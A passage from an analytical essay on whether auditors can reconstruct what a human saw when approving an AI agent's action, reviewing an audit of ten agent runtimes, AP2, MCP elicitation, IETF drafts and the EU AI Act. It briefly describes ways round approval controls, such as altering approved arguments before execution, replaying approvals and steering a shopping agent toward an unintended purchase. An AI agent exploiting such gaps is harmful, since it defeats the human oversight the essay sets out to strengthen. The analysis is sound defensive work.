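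The card can omit important details. The published procedure has no field for the body of a message, so two emails to the same person with different contents could produce the same card. It also keeps only the last recipient it finds in the form. If a page hid an attacker's address ahead of the boss's, the card would list only the boss. The actual program may handle this better. ASU's card avoids the recipient problem by listing every recipient in its title.

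For each approval, the browser logs the details it extracted, whether it showed the card, whether the user approved, and whether the action ran. An auditor could rebuild most of the card from this log. But the browser doesn't sign the log, so anyone who controls the computer can rewrite it, and a relying party has to trust the operator. The browser already draws the card and can identify the action it describes. If it also signed the card and the action with a key that the agent couldn't use, as browsers do under Secure Payment Confirmation, the log entry would become a display attestation.

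## How many current systems let an auditor rebuild the display?

An auditor who wants to know what the manager's screen showed for the $82,000 wire needs the system to have kept four things:

- the canonical action, tied to the approval so that nobody can swap it afterwards
- a fixed renderer, in a version that the auditor can run again
- a record, made at the time, of what the screen showed
- a signature that an outsider can check without trusting the operator

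The first three make re-derivation possible, and the signature lets people outside the organisation rely on the result.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes in October 2026, and none supplies all four by default. Some payment protocols and draft standards supply one or two.

### The audit of ten runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues wrote test programs for nine runtimes and replaced the language model with a stand-in, so that the results wouldn't depend on a model's choices. The tenth, OpenClaw, needs a real model, so they read its released code instead. One of the nine, smolagents, has no built-in approval step. CrewAI and AutoGen each have two ways to ask a person, which the audit lists separately, so the results have twelve rows.

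The binding test checked whether anyone other than the reviewer could change an action between approval and execution. A runtime failed if the ability to resume the paused run was enough to make it execute a different action. It got a partial result if this required write access to the run's stored data, and it passed if neither kind of access was enough. Of the eight rows Kodathala and colleagues could measure, three passed, one was partial and four failed.

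| Runtime | Binding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Ties each call to one canonical set of arguments and rejects any other |
| AutoGen, code approval | Pass | Executes exactly the code that the reviewer approved |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | Keeps the arguments on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | Rejects mismatched confirmations, but doesn't protect the stored arguments |
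| LangGraph | Fail | Doesn't fix the arguments at approval |
| Agno | Fail | Doesn't fix the arguments at approval |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Relies on the caller's copy of the arguments |
| CrewAI, tool hook | Fail (low severity) | Doesn't protect approved arguments from later code |

A binding failure can make re-derivation wrongly implicate the reviewer. Suppose the manager approves a wire to the supplier, but the beneficiary changes to account X before the runtime executes it. If the log contains only the executed action, even a correct renderer will show the auditor "beneficiary: account X", and the auditor may conclude that the manager saw those words.

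In five rows, an approval also worked a second time if someone restored the run to an earlier state, because the approval had no expiry time or one-time value of its own. An auditor could then find two identical payments but only one approval, and the reviewer would have seen a screen for at most one of the payments.

### Measured results and readings of code

The binding results were measured, but the results on rendering and signed records, which matter more for rebuilding a display, come from reading code and documentation. Kodathala and colleagues mark 32 entries in their table as judgments based on such reading and exclude them from their counts. They explain that no experiment could settle the entries on rendering and records, because the runtimes have no reference renderer or verifier to test.

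By their reading, no runtime produces an approval record that a third party could verify. Every runtime with structured arguments also passes the tool's name and arguments to the integrator, the developer who builds an application on the runtime, and lets the integrator decide what the reviewer sees.

I trust the claim that a documented interface has no way to sign approvals nearly as much as the measurements. Reading code is usually weaker evidence than running it, but this claim is easy to check, and one counterexample would refute it.

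OpenClaw comes closest to having a fixed renderer. Its approval card shows invisible characters, limits the length of the text and hides secrets. An auditor who knew the version could probably rerun the card's code on a stored command. But without a signed record, the auditor would have to trust the operator about which command the reviewer approved.

Kodathala and colleagues wrote manual test procedures for three proprietary coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, but didn't run the tests. Their audit therefore has no results for some of the best-known products that ask people for approval.

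### Three approval designs

Kodathala and colleagues also tested three designs for the approval step itself. Each supplies a different part of the evidence.

| | Microsoft's ADR 0030 | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Model Context Protocol form prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tied to the approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed renderer | Left to the host application | Sample card only | None, since the tool's server writes the text |
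| Record of what the screen showed | None reported | None specified | None specified |
| Reviewer's signature | No | Yes, or one by a trusted agent provider | No |

Under Architecture Decision Record (ADR) 0030, which Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit project accepted in June 2026, the toolkit hashes the whole action, uses each approval once, refuses to act if a check fails, and keeps a hash-chained log. A language model's output can't count as a person's approval. Kodathala and colleagues found the toolkit the strongest of the outside designs they tested, because it refused any action that was changed after approval. Apart from the number-format problem described earlier, their main reservation was that the toolkit doesn't limit how many requests can wait for approval at once, though ADR 0030 doesn't claim that it does.

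This design could give an auditor reliable evidence of the action, but not of what the screen showed. The host application draws the card, and the reviewer doesn't sign anything. To rebuild the display, the auditor would need the host's rendering code from the day of the approval, and the only evidence that the host used that code would be the operator's own records.

### What AP2's mandates prove about the screen

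AP2, which Google published, is a protocol for purchases by shopping agents. The user authorizes a purchase through two signed statements called mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the merchant-signed order. A component called the Trusted Surface shows the user the mandates' contents and obtains the signature. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* prohibits the Trusted Surface from using a language model, so a model can't write the summary there.

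When Kodathala and colleagues tested the binding in the reference software, the software rejected every attempt to redirect a payment or extend a permission. The sample card is weaker because it shows the payee's name, while the signature covers an identifier. The merchant chooses that name, and the card doesn't limit its length or reveal invisible characters in it. An auditor who regenerated the card would get the right name but couldn't tell from it which of two merchants the user thought they were paying. The specification doesn't have this fault, and an integrator can fix the card by displaying something unique to the payee.

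A sound binding in one component doesn't make the whole purchase consistent. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Tamarin to model AP2 and three other protocols in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*. They found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies across the four, in which individually valid steps can produce a payment or delivery that doesn't match the authorization. Their common model has eight roles, including the user, the agent and the wallet, but no separate role for the display.

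Under AP2's dispute rules, mandates may serve as evidence "as to what the user, and each role saw" after a verifier checks the signatures, recomputes the hash of the order, and confirms that the receipts match the mandates. None of these checks examines the Trusted Surface's output, so the mandates establish what the user saw only if the surface was neither malicious nor buggy.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the Trusted Surface doesn't use a language model, but it lists faithful display as a security requirement that a deployment might violate. It also finds that an attacker may not need a false display, because manipulating the agent's shopping beforehand can get the user to sign a valid mandate for an unintended purchase.

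Three other features of AP2 affect what an auditor can rebuild:

- One company may play several roles, or all of them. The business that runs the shopping agent could also run the Trusted Surface, and its account of the display would then have no independent support.
- A trusted agent provider may sign for the user with its own key. Such a mandate is closer to an operator's assertion than to a signature from the user's device.
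- In the autonomous mode, the user approves limits in advance and the agent later signs the final order. The user never sees that order, so the auditor has to render the earlier limits instead. For privacy, the agent gives a merchant or bank only the limits that it needs to check, so neither may hold everything that was on the user's screen.

An auditor would have to collect the missing parts from the shopping agent or the user. The specification leaves retention and retrieval out of scope, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone still has them.

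There is also little practice to examine. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 and built their own to test it.

### What a Model Context Protocol reply contains

The form prompt in the Model Context Protocol gives an auditor the least information about the display. Under the protocol's *Elicitation*, the tool's server writes a message and the client application displays it in whatever interface its developer chose. The client then returns "accept", "decline" or "cancel" with any data the user entered, but the reply includes no digest of the message or of an action. "Cancel" can mean that the user closed the dialog or that the browser failed to load, so the auditor can't infer from it that anyone saw the message.

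This is consistent with the protocol's software passing the audit, because the two results concern different things. The server keeps the arguments, so nobody can change them through the client's reply, but the server can still describe them in any way.

Kodathala and colleagues note that the specification directs sensitive interactions to another mode, in which the user opens a web page outside the client. But this is mandatory only for secrets such as passwords and payment credentials, so a server that already holds the credentials and needs only a yes or no can apparently use a form. The web page wouldn't solve the record problem either, because the client receives no information about what happened there and the specification doesn't require the server to keep a copy of the page.

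### What the draft standards would record

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), now known as AIMS, is the draft with the most institutional backing. Its authors include staff of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft and is developing it. Its requirements don't create legal duties.

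AIMS, by Kasselman and colleagues, allows an agent's own interface to ask the user to confirm a step, but that confirmation isn't authorization by itself. It has to be tied to a grant from an authorization server, which the agent doesn't control. In the case of the March emails, the firm's policy had a similar requirement, so a click in the agent's chat window didn't meet it.

The rule covers who records the approval, not what the reviewer reads. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the server send a request to the user's phone through CIBA, an existing protocol. Kodathala and colleagues point out that CIBA produces an access token instead of a user's signature over the details, and that the details come from the system making the request. The manager could therefore approve "invoice, $1.00" on a separate phone, and the resulting grant would be valid. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge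 that CIBA doesn't fit well when an agent needs confirmation mid-task, and that this may need more design work.

For audits, the draft requires tamper-evident logs with at least seven items. Here is a log entry for the wire that would seem to meet the minimum:

```
agent:                payments-agent-4
on behalf of:         manager
tool:                 bank connection
action and decision:  release wire, approved
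time and request ID:  10:14:07, 5531
risk state:           normal
revocations:          none
```

The entry doesn't contain the text that the manager read, the amount or the beneficiary, so no renderer could recover "$82,000" or "account X" from it. Zhao pointed out that the minimum in the version adopted by the working group includes the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as a recipient. The security foundation OWASP does ask for these arguments in its guidance. An operator may log more than the minimum, but one that logs only the minimum could comply with the draft and still leave an auditor without the data needed to rebuild the display.

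The draft also leaves the format of the log to implementers. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes to fill that gap with a signed record called a Permit, which commits to the exact request before the system sends it. A second record commits to what the system then sent. These records supply a fixed action and a signature that outsiders can check. But the signature covers the system's decision to allow, deny or challenge a request, and none of the fields that Munoz matches to the seven items holds the text that a person saw.

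### An empty place for the human approval

Schrock (2026) argues in *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* that the gap is general. Schrock lists eleven record formats and related documents for agents' actions that reserve a place for a person's approval without defining what belongs there. One has a field for an approver's decision, and another has a reference to an approval. A third, an IETF draft on auditing agents, calls for records that link intent, delegation, authorization and execution. It requires a signed grant, but nobody has yet been assigned to write the grant's format.

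Schrock's employer makes a format that could fill the gap, so the count isn't neutral. Schrock based the descriptions on each document's public text and invites corrections from the people who wrote them. The general pattern is believable, partly because leaving human approval to another specification is a normal way to limit a standard's scope. The pattern doesn't show that the eleven groups overlooked the problem.

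Under the proposal, a record could contain the approval evidence itself or a digest of it. Five rules would then apply in every format:

1. A field that merely asserts that a person approved doesn't count as evidence.
2. The evidence must be for the same action as the record.
3. The verifier reports whether the signatures are valid separately from whether it trusts whoever issued the evidence.
4. A missing approval counts as missing evidence, never as consent.
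5. If the record contains both the evidence and a digest, they must match.

These rules would prevent a common abuse, in which an operator attaches a genuine approval to a different action. They don't mention the display, so even if all eleven formats adopted them, an auditor would still learn only whose key approved which action, unless the attached evidence also covered what the reviewer was shown.

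Some proposals store the text shown to the reviewer. At least one framework draft, the IETF's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), lists such a proposal among its components, but none of the requirements in AIMS depends on that proposal.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act bear on this, and they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 12 requires these systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. What those people saw when they verified the match isn't on the list.

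Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This concerns the quality of the interface while the reviewer is using it, so a provider could comply without keeping a copy of what the reviewer saw.

According to Zhao, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

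Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If the logs never contained the screen text, keeping them doesn't help an auditor rebuild the display. Six months would also be far too short for a dispute like the one over Cigna's denials, where the first lawsuit came years after some of the decisions.

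The three articles don't require anyone to record what the overseer saw. The wording of Article 12 seems to leave room for a regulator to argue that displaying a recommendation to the overseer is an "event", and a technical standard could make that explicit. The $82,000 wire would probably fall outside the articles anyway, because paying a supplier isn't among the uses in Annex III.

### Can integrators add the missing parts?

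Developers of agent runtimes could reply that closing the gaps found in the audit isn't their job, because a runtime is a general tool. Few people would expect a toolkit for building websites to include an audit trail for bank transfers. Kodathala and colleagues partly agree, writing that a team could close several of the gaps by rendering the arguments carefully, storing each approval with a one-time value, and letting only a trusted service resume a paused run. Their ASU gateway shows that an outside component can supply a canonical action, a fixed card and a signed receipt using ordinary passkeys.

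I think the reply is right about what is possible but understates the work involved. If a runtime fails the binding test, the integrator has to improve the card, store the approved action separately, and compare it with what the runtime is about to execute.

The integrator also usually works for the operator, so an auditor has to trust the operator even when the record is carefully built, unless someone else holds the key and, preferably, writes the display software.

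If five clients each write their own renderer, an auditor has to obtain and check all five programs, in every version that was used. A shared format would avoid this, but the drafts that might provide one mostly omit the display.

Nobody in this literature has counted how many integrators do the extra work of recording what the reviewer was shown. Most probably keep the defaults, because adding a pause is enough to get a working approval step. The missing record goes unnoticed in daily use and is discovered only in a dispute, when it is too late to add it.

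### Does most of the field lack this?

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten open-source agent runtimes. Nine have an approval step, and they found no verifiable approval record in any of them. This evidence is fairly good. The ten aren't a random sample, but they include runtimes from OpenAI and Google and several independent projects. Kodathala and colleagues were comparing the runtimes with their own design, which might have made them strict, but they reported results unfavourable to that design and published their tests, so others can check the findings.

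The evidence doesn't cover proprietary coding agents, which the audit left out, or approval tools that companies build for themselves. For ordinary workflow tools, the main evidence is Schrock's description of a click in a database. Some payment systems and hardware wallets are a partial exception because they already tie a displayed amount and payee to a signature.

The evidence supports only a narrow claim about what open-source runtimes provide by default, though it is reasonable to guess that most approval systems don't let an auditor rebuild the display. Even the narrow claim could go out of date quickly. Kodathala and colleagues tested three releases of Agno, and the newest no longer executed the same approved call twice unless someone restored an earlier state. It still didn't lock the arguments at approval. An auditor should test the release that was running on the day of the approval,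 since the current one may behave differently.
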